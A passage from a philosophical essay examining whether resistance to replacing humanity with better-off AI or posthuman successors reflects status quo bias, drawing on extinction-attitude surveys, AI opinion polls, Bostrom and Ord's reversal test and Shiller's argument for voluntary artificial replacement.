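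The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States to one of five versions of the question. They also gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who regard reducing existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction, as the most important cause. The table shows the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential risk group |
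|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills humans | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Catastrophe makes humans sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Catastrophe kills humans, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Catastrophe kills humans, who would otherwise reach a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

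The species at risk already exists in every version, so status quo bias may have influenced all the answers. But it can't easily explain why the British figure rises from 23% to 77%, so the rise must have other causes.

In the zebra version, people probably felt less for the individual victims and so thought more about the species. The result shows that many people see a special loss in the end of a species other than their own. Partiality towards humans can't explain this, but conservatism about value or existence bias could. The result doesn't mean that people cared more about zebras than about humans, because each participant compared two losses within a single species.

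The sterilisation version is the closest to the successor case because nobody dies. In the pooled British and American answers, 39% found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 22% when the catastrophe killed people. The rise was clear in Britain, but in the United States it could have been due to chance (p = 0.059). The higher figure suggests that concern for the people killed had hidden some concern about the end of humanity. About six in ten still thought the step to 80% was worse. They may have been thinking of people who want children and can't have them, a harm that the successor case need not involve.

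In another version, the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity could recover from losing most of its members but not from losing all of them. This reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Many people had apparently not thought much about future generations until someone mentioned them. Quick survey answers about replacement may be an equally poor guide to how people value humanity's future or that of its successors.

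The utopian version had the largest effect. It described a future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach even if it first had to recover from losing 80% of its members. People's judgments seem to depend partly on how good the lost future would have been. Because that future would be very different from the present, a general preference for the status quo doesn't explain well why people would mind losing it. A narrower attachment to the existence of human beings could still have contributed. Only the utopian version mentioned that all human knowledge and culture would be lost forever, which may explain some of the effect. If so, people would object less to humanity being replaced by successors who kept our books and music.

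In both national samples, participants who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well people resist an intuitive answer, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is weak evidence against the view that the judgment is a careless habit, though some biases persist even when people think carefully.

The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the three outcomes in some other order. In the basic version, that was 17% of the British participants and 34% of the Oxford students. That group would include anyone who thinks the world would be better off without humans, so the table can't show how common that view is.

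These experiments also give only indirect support to the first step of the debunking argument, because nothing replaces humanity in any version. A total utilitarian could judge extinction uniquely bad when it leaves the world empty and still choose the successors in the successor case.

In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues come closer to isolating an attachment to humanity itself. They asked people to compare a humanity with one billion people alive at a time that lasts 300 years with a humanity of one million at a time that lasts 300,000 years. Both futures contain 300 billion years of human life and the same total happiness. People preferred the smaller, longer-lasting humanity. Attachment to humanity's present size can't explain this, because one million is much further from today's population than one billion is. Coleman and colleagues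 conclude that people want humanity to continue for reasons beyond welfare, and they suggest that a long human future makes people's own lives feel more meaningful. But the participants may have wanted civilisation to last, whoever carried it on, and the researchers didn't test this by offering them a successor to humanity.

### Enhanced humans, uploaded minds and rule by AI

The *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, a series from the Sentience Institute, asks about beings that might one day succeed us. In the first wave, which surveyed 1,232 Americans in 2021, 63% supported a ban on developing AI-enhanced humans and 65% a ban on robot-human hybrids. For 2023, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports 66% and 68% from the main survey, and 71% and 72% from a supplementary one. The supplement asked about these bans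 alongside questions on risk and safety, while the main survey emphasised morality, which may account for some of the difference. The AIMS percentages exclude people with no opinion, so support among all respondents is lower.

Support for a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences, rose from 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023 to 66% in the next wave, in late 2024 (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). The institute ran another wave in 2025, but *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) gives no results from it.

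If wellbeing is what matters, only sentient successors could have a future worth 120, so most of these respondents would ban the machines that could make replacement an improvement. Many of them also doubt that such machines are possible. In the 2024 wave, 35% thought AI could ever be sentient, 25% thought it could not, and 40% were not sure. If a survey told people to value a machine future at 120, most of them would have to assume something they don't believe.

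Support for these bans is consistent with status quo bias, since a ban keeps things as they are. But people might support a ban because they expect the new beings to be dangerous, or because they think only the rich could afford to be enhanced. Respondents were not told that enhanced humans would live better lives or take anyone's place.

A survey question about mind uploading, copying a person's mind into a computer, includes more of the case for change. *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 59% of Americans in the 2023 supplement opposed uploading. One of the two questions on the subject, reproduced in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), included the view that uploaded people could use fewer resources, live longer without disease and be more intelligent. It also included the opposing view that they would no longer be truly human and that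 uploading would distract us from improving the real world. The question comes close to describing a posthuman future as better, but it presents the benefits as one side's opinion, which respondents could reject. Some may also have opposed uploading because they thought the upload would be a copy and the original person would die.

A more recent poll asked about futures that AI companies hope for. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reported in November on a survey of slightly more than 2,000 Americans by the polling firm Blue Rose Research:

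| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Oppose a world without work | 65% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

Teslo concludes that Americans reject even an AI future that goes well. They certainly reject much of what AI's makers call going well, but they might still accept a future they themselves believed to be better. Teslo suggests that people sense they would lose control over their lives, which would be an ordinary reason to say no. Humans also continue to exist in all of these futures, and none of the reported questions is about replacement. People could hate the idea of living under AI and still be content for machines to replace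 humanity long after they and their children have died.

The wording of such questions also matters. The Blue Rose poll found that a majority favored stopping AI, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reports that Americans want to slow its development rather than stop it.

The polls also don't show how much weight people put on humanity's survival. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presents a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. People may think that politicians can do nothing about the risk, or they may not have thought about it much, as Schubert and colleagues' reminder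 also suggests. Either way, concern about extinction is weak evidence of whether someone would give humanity's future enough extra weight to choose it in the successor case.

### What no study has yet varied

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have described an AI or posthuman successor as better than humanity and measured how many people would accept it. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) probably comes closest. Its 600 participants were told about robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans, watched a video of a realistic avatar, and rated their moral concern for the robots. This design removes some of the usual reasons for preferring humans, which a good study of succession would also need to do. But people can care about how we treat robots without wanting robots to replace us. The participants also came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for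 research, and Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis found that Americans recruited there express less moral concern for AI than a nationally representative sample does.

The first step of the debunking argument is plausible but largely untested. People dislike extinction, want humanity to last and are wary of many of the beings that might follow us, but nobody seems to have run an experiment on what they would choose if they accepted that the successors' future would be better.

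The third step has even less support. No study appears to have varied which civilisation is current, the way Samuelson and Zeckhauser varied which investment was current. Researchers would have to tell some participants that humans already exist and could be replaced by successors, and others that the successors already exist and could be replaced by humans. Schubert and colleagues varied the victims, the harm and the future at stake, but not which civilisation already existed. If status quo bias makes humanity more appealing by the same amount in every version of their study, their results can't reveal it.

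The claim that status quo bias explains the preference for humanity is so far an extrapolation from experiments on investments, jobs and local laws. It could still be true, and a first test would not need many people. Suppose participants would split evenly between the two civilisations if neither was current. If the bias were as strong as Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated, about 59% would choose humans when humans were current, and 41% would when the successors were. A study with about 115 people in each group would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting that difference. The researchers would also need to check that participants accepted that the successors' future was better. If the choices stayed the same whichever civilisation was current, that would be strong evidence against the third step. If they changed, the cause could be either status quo bias or conservatism about value.

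## The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test, which requires no experimental participants, for disputes about human enhancement. In these disputes, supporters of a new technology suspect its opponents of a bias against novelty, and the opponents can accuse the supporters of a bias towards it. Their main example is a medically safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence, such as a genetic treatment. Many people think its overall consequences would be bad. They worry that cleverer people would get bored more quickly, compete harder and invent worse weapons, or that the enhanced would oppress everyone else. Bostrom and Ord ask these people whether it would be good to lower human intelligence by some equally safe method. Hardly anyone thinks so. The opponents therefore seem to believe that a small change in either direction would make the world worse, and Bostrom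 and Ord ask them to explain why the present level would be better than those just above and below it.

In its general form, the test applies to any parameter, meaning a quantity that could be higher or lower. Someone who thinks that a proposed change to the parameter would have bad overall consequences should consider a change in the opposite direction. If they think this would also be bad overall, the onus is on them "to explain why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". If they can't, we have reason to suspect irrational status quo bias.

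Some opponents of enhancement pass the reversal test easily. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects that genetic enhancement would give parents too much control over what their children are like, but he also seems to think that parents already have too much, and so would welcome less. The US President's Council on Bioethics found the test harder. In a report on biotechnology, it suggested that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, and wondered whether we should then undo some of the past century's gains in life expectancy. It decided that it would not favour this, added that it did not consider the present lifespan ideal, and soon dropped the subject. Bostrom and Ord think that if the council believes both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse, it should argue for that view.

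The test applies only to arguments about consequences. Someone who believes that altering human genes is wrong whatever the results does not need to claim that intelligence is at its best level.

### Three peaks in 101 settings

The test relies on a probability argument, which can be illustrated with a dial that has 101 settings, from 0 to 100. A curve showing how good the consequences of each setting would be has three peaks, at 20, 50 and 80. Each peak is a local optimum, a setting from which every small change makes things worse. From any of the other 98 settings, at least one small change would be an improvement. If the dial is equally likely to be at any setting, the chance that it is at a peak is 3 in 101, or about 3%. A person who opposes turning it either way is claiming that it happens to be at one of those three settings.

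The 3% figure assumes that the dial was set without regard to the consequences. If somebody had turned it one notch at a time and kept only the changes that helped, it would have ended up at a peak. The figure also depends on how finely we divide the dial. With 1,001 settings and the same three peaks, it falls to 0.3%, so it shouldn't be treated as a measurement. Still, most settings are not peaks, and someone who thinks we are on one should be able to explain how we got there.

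Larger changes weaken the argument, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose the three peaks are equally high and slope down evenly on both sides, and the only available change is a jump of ten notches. Someone at 47 is not at a peak, but jumping to either 57 or 37 would take them further from the peak at 50. Both jumps would be harmful from any setting within four notches of a peak. That covers 27 of the 101 settings, so the chance that both are harmful is now about 27%, and opposing two drastic changes is much less suspicious than opposing two slight ones.

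We also can't tell from the curve which way to turn the dial. At 30, only turning it down is an improvement. To conclude that we should raise intelligence, Bostrom and Ord must also judge that lowering it would be bad. Nearly everyone agrees, which is why the example works so well. If one of the two changes must be an improvement and lowering intelligence isn't, raising it must be.

The reversal test shifts the burden of proof but doesn't show that the status quo is wrong. Someone may be right that 50 is the best setting without being able to explain why. Bostrom and Ord say that defenders of the status quo can often meet the challenge. At one point, though, they infer that if people change their minds after taking the test, status quo bias must have affected their earlier judgment. This seems too quick, because thinking about the opposite change may have given people a new reason. Someone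 who has never considered how low intelligence harms a society may learn something from the test even if they had no bias to begin with.

History gives some independent reason to suspect status quo bias. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* points out that some countries once banned coffee, a mild cognitive enhancer that people now drink routinely. But people have also been right to resist some new things, and the reversal test doesn't identify people who favor change too much. An enthusiast who wants more intelligence and not less passes automatically, however poor their reasons. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, argues that unwarranted optimism about technology may be as strong as status quo bias, and proposes a separate test for it.

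### Four ways to meet the burden

Bostrom and Ord consider four arguments for rejecting both changes. They think that each can succeed in some cases but that none succeeds against raising intelligence.

**Evolutionary adaptation.** If a larger or smaller value of a trait had served our ancestors better, natural selection would have favoured it. This is a good argument about the size of the human heart relative to the body, since a heart of the wrong size would have killed people. It is weaker for intelligence. Our ancestors didn't need to read or do arithmetic. Large brains also required more food, which was scarce, and made births more dangerous, whereas many people today have plenty to eat and access to caesarean sections. A useful combination of genes may never have evolved if each gene was harmful alone. Selection also favours traits that help people reproduce, whether or not those traits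 make their lives better.

In later work, Bostrom gives this defence more weight. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, accept that attempts to enhance complex evolved systems often fail or backfire. They ask anyone who proposes an enhancement to explain why, if it is so beneficial, we haven't already evolved it. Sometimes there is a good explanation. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, so a treatment that gave people more mental energy but required more calories would once have done more harm than good and might now be worthwhile. A drug that let people sleep less is more doubtful, because sleep has important functions that scientists don't understand well. The challenge places part of the burden of justification on the person proposing the change. This doesn't contradict the original test, which assumed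 a safe method, but real treatments can't simply be assumed safe.

Differences between people also pose a problem for the evolutionary defence. In *Normal Human Variation*, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) agree that our present traits are not simply random, but point out that most traits have no single natural level. The average IQ, for example, is 100, but only about a quarter of people score within five points of it. If 100 were the ideal, we would have a reason to move the other three quarters towards it, which would mean making many people less intelligent. A defender of the status quo could reply that the mixture is ideal, rather than any one level. Kahane and Savulescu answer that the mixture comes from the same blind processes. About 1% of people are psychopaths, and it would be remarkable if that were exactly the right number.

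Transition costs may outweigh the benefits of a change even if the new state would be better, as with converting the United States to metric units. More intelligent children might need new school curricula, more difficult games and parents who could keep up with them. Bostrom and Ord reply that society would bear these costs once and benefit permanently. If the transition costs total 50 units and the gain is 2 units a year, the gains equal the costs after 25 years. They add that officials already rewrite school curricula for trivial reasons, and that clever children often have less clever parents, yet nobody wishes the children were duller. But they admit that weighing transition costs takes intuition, which may itself be biased, and they devised the double reversal test partly for this reason.

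In another of their examples, transition costs justify keeping the status quo. A treatment that made everyone four inches taller would be a nuisance, because tailors, architects and car makers have worked to fit people of the present height, and it would have no obvious benefit. Being four inches shorter would also be a nuisance. Someone who rejects both changes can point to these problems, so there is no reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord don't mean the example to be realistic, since people have grown taller through better nutrition, which is welcome.

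The height example also shows that a status quo can become a local optimum because people adapt to it. Nobody chose our average height for its consequences, but once people had built doorways and car seats around it, small changes in either direction became disruptive. The 3% figure becomes less useful the longer people have lived with a status quo and the more they have arranged around it. Someone defending the status quo still has to show that the disruption of rearranging things would outweigh the gain, which is easy for height and hard for intelligence.

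**Risk.** People who doubt that the present setting is the best may still be wise to keep it. Suppose two curves are equally likely. On one, turning the dial up would gain 2 and turning it down would lose 6. On the other, turning it up would lose 6 and turning it down would gain 2. We know that the present setting isn't the best, but either change has an expected value of −2, because 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −2. Rejecting both changes is therefore reasonable and requires no coincidence. This seems to me the most widely useful of the four defences, even before we consider the value of waiting to learn more.

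Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty is a reason to keep the status quo only if expected losses exceed expected gains, and that people can picture the dangers of higher intelligence more easily than its benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen music, literature or humour. Greater intelligence might also protect us from other dangers, such as pandemics, so even a very cautious person has some reason to want it.

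In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) is less optimistic about what our intelligence would have done for the tribe. Its members could probably have learned to live longer, but Clarke sees no good reason to think they would have been happier, since people in simple pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones. This is a fair correction to the example. It makes the hidden benefits of enhancement look less certain than Bostrom and Ord suppose, though it doesn't affect the point about pandemics or suggest that we would gain by becoming less intelligent.

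On person-affecting moral views, we should benefit people who exist now or who will exist whatever we do, but we have no general reason to create people just because their lives would be very good. Someone with such a view could accept that more intelligent people would live better lives and still see no reason to create them. Bostrom and Ord reply that hardly anyone would approve of deliberately selecting embryos with disorders that cause severe intellectual disability, and that the reasons against doing so may also be reasons to select for higher intelligence. For example, people alive today would benefit if the next generation were better at curing diseases and looking after the old.

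The reply is simpler for people who already exist. No sensible adult would choose to become slightly less intelligent, so anyone who also refuses to become slightly more intelligent has to explain why their present level is better than either alternative. A very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person they were. Bostrom and Ord compare this to growing up, which changes children profoundly but which we don't regard as bad for them. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because we expect children to grow up but don't expect adults to become unrecognisable.

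### What the burden requires

Clarke also argues that Bostrom and Ord should modify their description of the reversal test and clarify what burden of proof it imposes, that they miss one way of meeting this burden, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think.

Bostrom and Ord's wording suggests that defenders of the status quo bear the burden of showing that it is a local optimum. But Bostrom and Ord also accept transition costs as an answer, and an American who doesn't want to pay for new road signs can still agree that the metric system is better. The risk defence doesn't require the status quo to be best either. It would be more accurate to require a good reason for rejecting change in both directions, whether or not the status quo is best. This version is fairer but weakens the test, because the rarity of local optima counts heavily against the claim that the status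 quo is one, and much less against the claim that changing it isn't worthwhile.

Bostrom and Ord generally ask people who oppose change in both directions only for "some good reason". Failing to give one raises the suspicion of status quo bias but doesn't refute their view. A stronger demand would be unreasonable, because if people had to prove that no small change could possibly help, nobody could defend any level of anything, including the speed limit and the length of the school day.

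Clarke is also right that there are more than four defences. Conservatism about value would supply another, although Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, argue that the philosopher G. A. Cohen's version does not support a sweeping objection to enhancement. Bostrom and Ord can accept further defences without giving up the test, because they describe their four arguments as their best attempts on their opponents' behalf and allow that someone might pass in another way. A fifth defence makes the test easier to pass, but people who reject both changes still have to offer a defence.

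Bostrom and Ord think the test applies in principle to any proposed change in a continuous parameter, but they expect its usefulness to vary from case to case. One of the limits visible in their paper concerns inequality. For the case where only the rich could afford to become more intelligent, they suggest asking whether it would be better for the rich to suffer slight brain damage, and few people would say yes. But the same question doesn't work for people of average welfare, because making them either better or worse off would increase inequality. As far as equality is concerned, they really are at a local optimum. The test works best for small changes to a quantity that nobody has deliberately set and that other things don't closely depend on.

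### Changing one trait at a time

Nordmann (2007) raises a more basic objection in *If and Then*, a critique of speculative ethics. He denies that a human being is a collection of parameters, each of which is or isn't at an optimum and which engineers could improve in isolation. Shakespeare, for example, was not an ordinary man with one parameter increased. For Nordmann, a talent can flourish only in a world where it can be used.

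Nordmann also accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between believing that human nature is already optimal and endorsing enhancement. He says they reverse the burden of proof. In his view, people who promise enhancement should have to produce evidence, just as people who warn about global warming do. He compares the reversal to creationists' demand for absolute proof of evolution.

These two complaints are the easier ones to answer. The four defences are all ways of opposing enhancement, and only the evolutionary one says that human nature is at an optimum. Someone who ignores the subject because they think intelligence treatments are too remote to discuss, or because they have no idea what the effects would be, hasn't judged either change to be bad and so doesn't have to explain anything. Clarke adds that the comparison with creationism fails because creationists are trying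 to evade a mass of evidence for evolution, and there is no similar mass of evidence against enhancement.

The objection about separate parameters is more serious, and biology partly supports it. *Ecological Engineering*, a 2012 paper, describes mice that scientists genetically modified to improve some aspects of their memory. The mice also became much more sensitive to pain. If raising intelligence always altered something else, the curve the test relies on would leave out part of what matters.

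The best reply, from Kahane and Savulescu, is that our traits already have mixed and tangled effects. They discuss citalopram, an antidepressant that raises levels of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. In one experiment, people who took citalopram became less willing to approve of killing one person to save several. The philosophers John Harris and Sarah Chan took this as a sign that serotonin makes moral judgment worse, and wondered whether a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on a plane in 2009 could have done so if he had been more averse to harming people. Kahane and Savulescu doubt that the experiment shows this. But if it did, they argue, that would be a reason to lower serotonin rather than leave it where it is. Everyone has some serotonin, and the present level has its own good and bad effects, so the bad effects of raising it don't show that the present level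 is best.

This reply works when the side effects reverse along with the change. If a little more serotonin makes people too timid, for example, a little less should make them bolder. But the reply fails when the disturbance itself does the damage, whichever direction the change takes. Suppose that raising intelligence has a value of 5 and lowering it has a value of −5, but altering the brain in either direction also disrupts other functions, which has a value of −7. Raising intelligence then has a total value of −2, and lowering it has a total value of −12. Both changes are bad, although more intelligence would be good if we could get it without the disruption. A person can therefore reject both changes without making a mistake, even if intelligence is not already at its best level.

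Nordmann's objection is therefore best understood as another way of meeting the burden, and like the others it has to apply to the particular case. Bostrom and Ord's example assumes a medically safe treatment, which rules out some of this damage but not, say, a loss of patience or of interest in other people. Experiments would have to establish whether a real treatment had such effects. According to *Genetic Engineering and Human Mental Ecology*, a 2017 paper, some genes are tightly bound up with others while some act fairly independently, so there is no general answer. Kahane and Savulescu mention that modern nutrition, hygiene and medicine have already made people taller and longer-lived and raised their IQs. These changes arrived together without anyone planning the combination. A critic who thinks that human traits are too closely connected for anyone to improve them safely needs to explain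 why this large, imprecise intervention turned out so well.

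## Applying the reversal test to replacing humanity

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test for proposals to alter human beings, and in their main example humans still exist to benefit from the change. Replacing humanity is a different kind of proposal, so before we apply the test to people who reject it, we need to know what its supporters want and why they think replacement would be an improvement.

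### Shiller's argument

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that we should eventually engineer our own extinction so that artificial beings with better lives can have the planet's resources. According to the 2024 commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, like Moravec, had already suggested that such a replacement could be desirable. But Shiller sets out premises that a reader can accept or reject one at a time.

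Two of Shiller's premises concern technology. The first is that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, so that they can fall in love, write novels and feel joy. Shiller argues briefly in a footnote that if signals between neurons control everything we do, and artificial parts can do the neurons' work, then artificial creatures could act just as we do, but admits that it is debatable whether they would also have experiences like ours. The second premise is that designers could fairly easily leave out the worst human traits. Evolution has left us ageing, craving things we can't have and treating each other cruelly, but successors could be wise, kind and permanently healthy. These premises are one way to arrive at the figure of 120 in the successor case, and anyone who rejects either has an ordinary reason to doubt that figure.

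The moral premise starts from a principle few people would deny, which is that we should not make ourselves a little better off if doing so harms future generations far more than it helps us. This seems true even though our choices affect who will be born. If we burn more coal, people will meet and have children at different times, so most of those who suffer from the warmer climate would never have existed under a cleaner policy, but burning the coal still seems wrong. Shiller thinks we should then also accept the Future Beneficence Principle, which says we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when we would lose comparatively little by doing so, even if this changes who those generations are.

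Shiller argues that when our choice determines who exists, it is hard to accept a duty not to make the future worse while denying a duty to make it better. Suppose one policy leads to people whose lives are worth 60 each, and another leads to different people whose lives are worth 80. Choosing the worse policy harms none of its people, because they would not exist under the other one. If the choice is wrong, it must be because 60 is less than 80, which is equally a reason to choose 80 when 80 would be an improvement. Shiller adds that nearly every long-term policy does some harm, so if only harms counted, we could hardly do anything. This shows that benefits must count for something, but not that they count as much as harms.

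In a footnote, Shiller considers one way to save the distinction. Perhaps the future is already on a certain course, and we must not make it worse than that but needn't make it better. Shiller replies that it is not obvious how to identify such a course when so much depends on what we do. This seems too quick in the case of replacement, since the fairly obvious default is that people go on having children. A critic would then ask why the default should matter morally, which brings back the dispute about the status quo.

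Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and the resources that keep humans alive could support artificial creatures with much better lives. The philosopher Julian Savulescu holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller extends this idea to the choice between human and artificial children. He concludes that once we can design creatures who live significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should let them take our place.

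Shiller suggests that each human generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Shiller does not want anyone killed, coerced or forbidden to have children. Shiller leaves open whether we have a duty to bring this about, and says only that it would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do. Apart from the numbers, this scenario is almost exactly the successor case.

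The premise about what people would lose deserves more attention than Shiller gives it. Shiller considers whether the last humans would feel lonely or despairing, but many people also want grandchildren, and Coleman and colleagues suggested that the prospect of a long human future makes people's own lives feel more meaningful. If so, replacement would be a loss to everyone who knew it was coming. That loss could still be small compared with the benefit to all later generations, and the figures in the successor case already include it.

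Shiller allows that a sceptic can read the argument in reverse, as a reason to reject one of its premises. In another footnote, Shiller says that a stronger thesis is about as plausible, namely that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give the resources to artificial creatures. This may encourage the reverse reading, since some readers will think a principle with this consequence can't be right.

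At the end, Shiller suggests that reluctance to accept the conclusion comes from attachment to our own existence, and that such attachments bias us in favour of our own sex, race or species. This is a charge of unfair partiality, and evidence that people cling to inherited bonds doesn't support it. Shiller comes closer to the reversal test when answering the objection that human imperfections make life worthwhile. Shiller says it is extremely unlikely that we "lucked into just the right amounts of misery and impediments for an optimal life". Nobody feels lucky to be susceptible to cancer, and parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that later success will mean more.

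This is Bostrom and Ord's probability argument applied to hardship, and it works. But if human life contains too much hardship, the obvious conclusion is that we should reduce it, and we could do that while remaining human. Shiller replies that starting from scratch would probably be easier than repairing bodies and minds that nobody designed for easy repair, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. These claims about engineering and resources may be true, but the fact that we are unlikely to be at an optimum doesn't support them.

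### Which parameter changes?

To use the reversal test against someone who rejects replacement, a critic has to name a quantity that replacement would change and then ask whether changing it the other way would also be bad. The result depends on which of several quantities the critic picks.

Replacing humanity with cleverer successors would raise average mental capacity, and replacing it with duller ones would lower it. Presumably almost everyone would reject the duller successors too, so the critic can ask why the present level of capacity should be best. But a person can reject both replacements without thinking that it is. A woman who won't exchange her dog for a cleverer or duller one needn't believe that her dog has the ideal level of intelligence. She wants to keep that dog, and she might be delighted if training made it cleverer.

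It is therefore more revealing to ask about changing human intelligence without replacing humans. Someone who would welcome cleverer human grandchildren passes the test, because they want capacity to rise and object only to raising it through replacement. Someone who opposes both replacement and every enhancement of human intelligence, and would also oppose a reduction, faces the challenge that Bostrom and Ord set out, and may answer it with one of the defences they discuss. Here the test points to a possible bias about enhancement, but the person might have quite different reasons for opposing replacement.

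Another parameter we could test is the share of minds that are not human. If we leave animals out, this share is now zero or close to it, and replacement would raise it to 100%. The share can't fall below zero, so there is no opposite change to consider. The probability argument also becomes much weaker. On the dial with 101 settings, local optima were rare because turning it either way had to make things worse, but at the end of the dial only one direction is available. If we know nothing about whether the first small step would help or harm, the chance that the present setting is a local optimum is about 50%, not 3%, so a person who opposes the step isn't relying on an unlikely coincidence.

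If animals are counted, humans are already a tiny minority of the world's minds, so replacing them would raise the nonhuman share only slightly. The end of humanity would be a very small change by this measure, which suggests that the share of nonhuman minds is not what people care about.

The reversal test would be more useful in a world that humans and machine minds already shared. Suppose half of all minds were machines. People who opposed raising the share to 60% could say whether they would like it to fall to 40%. Those who favour humans would say yes and pass the test. Those who wanted to keep it at exactly 50% would need to explain why an even split was better than either alternative, and if they couldn't, it would be reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

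The critic could also measure distance from present human nature, which replacement by very different beings would greatly increase. But this distance is now zero by definition, so every change increases it, whether the change makes us wiser or more foolish. The same problem arose when the test was applied to equality. Most people would presumably dislike a large change in any direction, but the test needs opposite changes, and no two of these are opposites.

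This measure also assumes what is in dispute. Any existing population is at distance zero from itself, so someone who always wants to keep the distance small would defend whichever population happened to exist. A critic can call that pure status quo bias, a conservative about value can call it loyalty to something good, and the reversal test can't show which description is right. The test works again when we apply it to individual human traits. Many people would like humans to be less cruel and to stay healthy for longer, and wouldn't want the reverse. They don't believe human nature is already at its best, but they can still refuse to give it up.

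None of the three measures provides a good test of the refusal to be replaced. The reversal test works for particular human traits, which we could change without ending humanity, but it doesn't work for changes in who exists.

### The *Australopithecus* tribe

Bostrom and Ord's example of the *Australopithecus* tribe seems to connect enhancement to replacement. If the tribe had refused to become as intelligent as modern humans, poetry would never have existed. We can no better foresee what minds beyond ours might enjoy than the tribe could have foreseen poetry.

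In Bostrom and Ord's story, the members of the tribe enhance themselves. They lose their old way of thinking but are still there to enjoy the new one, so the change is an enhancement for each of them. It may also be a replacement, because if every member accepts it and their children inherit it, creatures like us will take the place of creatures like them. The example is persuasive partly because the enhancement and the replacement happen together. We picture the tribe missing out on music, and we feel that its members had a reason to want it.

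In a version closer to the successor case, the tribe stays as it is, has no more children and leaves its valley to modern humans from elsewhere. Its members now miss out on the music whatever they decide. They could still have a reason to accept, since the valley would contain better lives, but that reason doesn't depend on any gain to them. Under the reversal test, a tribe that refuses to become either more or less intelligent has to explain why its present level is best. A tribe that refuses to give up its valley to either clever or dull strangers doesn't have to explain this, because it hasn't claimed that any level of intelligence is best.

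*Unpicking Extinction*, an online discussion, illustrates how much the way humanity is replaced can matter. It holds that if all of humanity gradually turned into something else, this would be classified as the extinction of *Homo sapiens* but would not be bad. It also holds that if a branch of superhumans wiped out everyone else, this would be very bad, partly because the survivors would be murderers. The successor case involves neither gradual change in existing people nor murder, so agreement about these two cases doesn't settle it.

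We are also poor judges of the tribe's decision, because we are the successors. When we feel relieved that our ancestors didn't stay as they were, we are approving of the outcome that exists, as existence bias would lead us to do. If the tribe had refused and its descendants were alive today, contented and unmusical, they would probably approve of its refusal too.

The example shows that the present inhabitants of a world may badly underestimate what could follow them, which is a reason to raise a low estimate of the successors' future. But in the successor case, the 120 already includes every pleasure we can't imagine, so the example gives no further reason to choose it.

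### Two limits of the test

Even with a suitable parameter, we would learn little about replacement by reasoning about small changes, because replacement is a large change from one population to another. Suppose that humans and successors would get along badly. A world of humans alone is worth 100, a world with one successor for every nine humans is worth 95, an evenly mixed world is worth 90, and a world of successors alone is worth 120. A person who says that humanity is at a local optimum would then be right, since adding a few successors makes things worse, even though replacing everyone would be better.

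Conversely, replacing humanity could be a disaster even if humanity is not at a local optimum. Slightly more intelligent humans might have a future worth 105, while the successors that someone actually builds might have a future worth 10. So whether humanity is at a local optimum doesn't tell us whether to replace it.

The reversal test has another limit in the successor case. Bostrom and Ord designed it to detect a cognitive error in which a person incorrectly judges one option to be better than another because it is the status quo. A person who accepts the figures of 100 and 120 thinks that replacement would have better consequences, so if they still refuse it, they haven't made that error. They may be making another mistake, such as giving weight to something that deserves none, but the rarity of local optima can't show this, because they never claimed that humanity was at one.

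Nebel restates the reversal test so that it applies to preferences as well as to beliefs about what is better. This version does apply to the person who refuses, since they prefer the status quo to a change in either direction. They should explain why, but the probability argument no longer counts against them. They could reply that existing valuable things deserve some loyalty, or that they are human and care more about humans. Whether these are good reasons is a question for moral philosophy.

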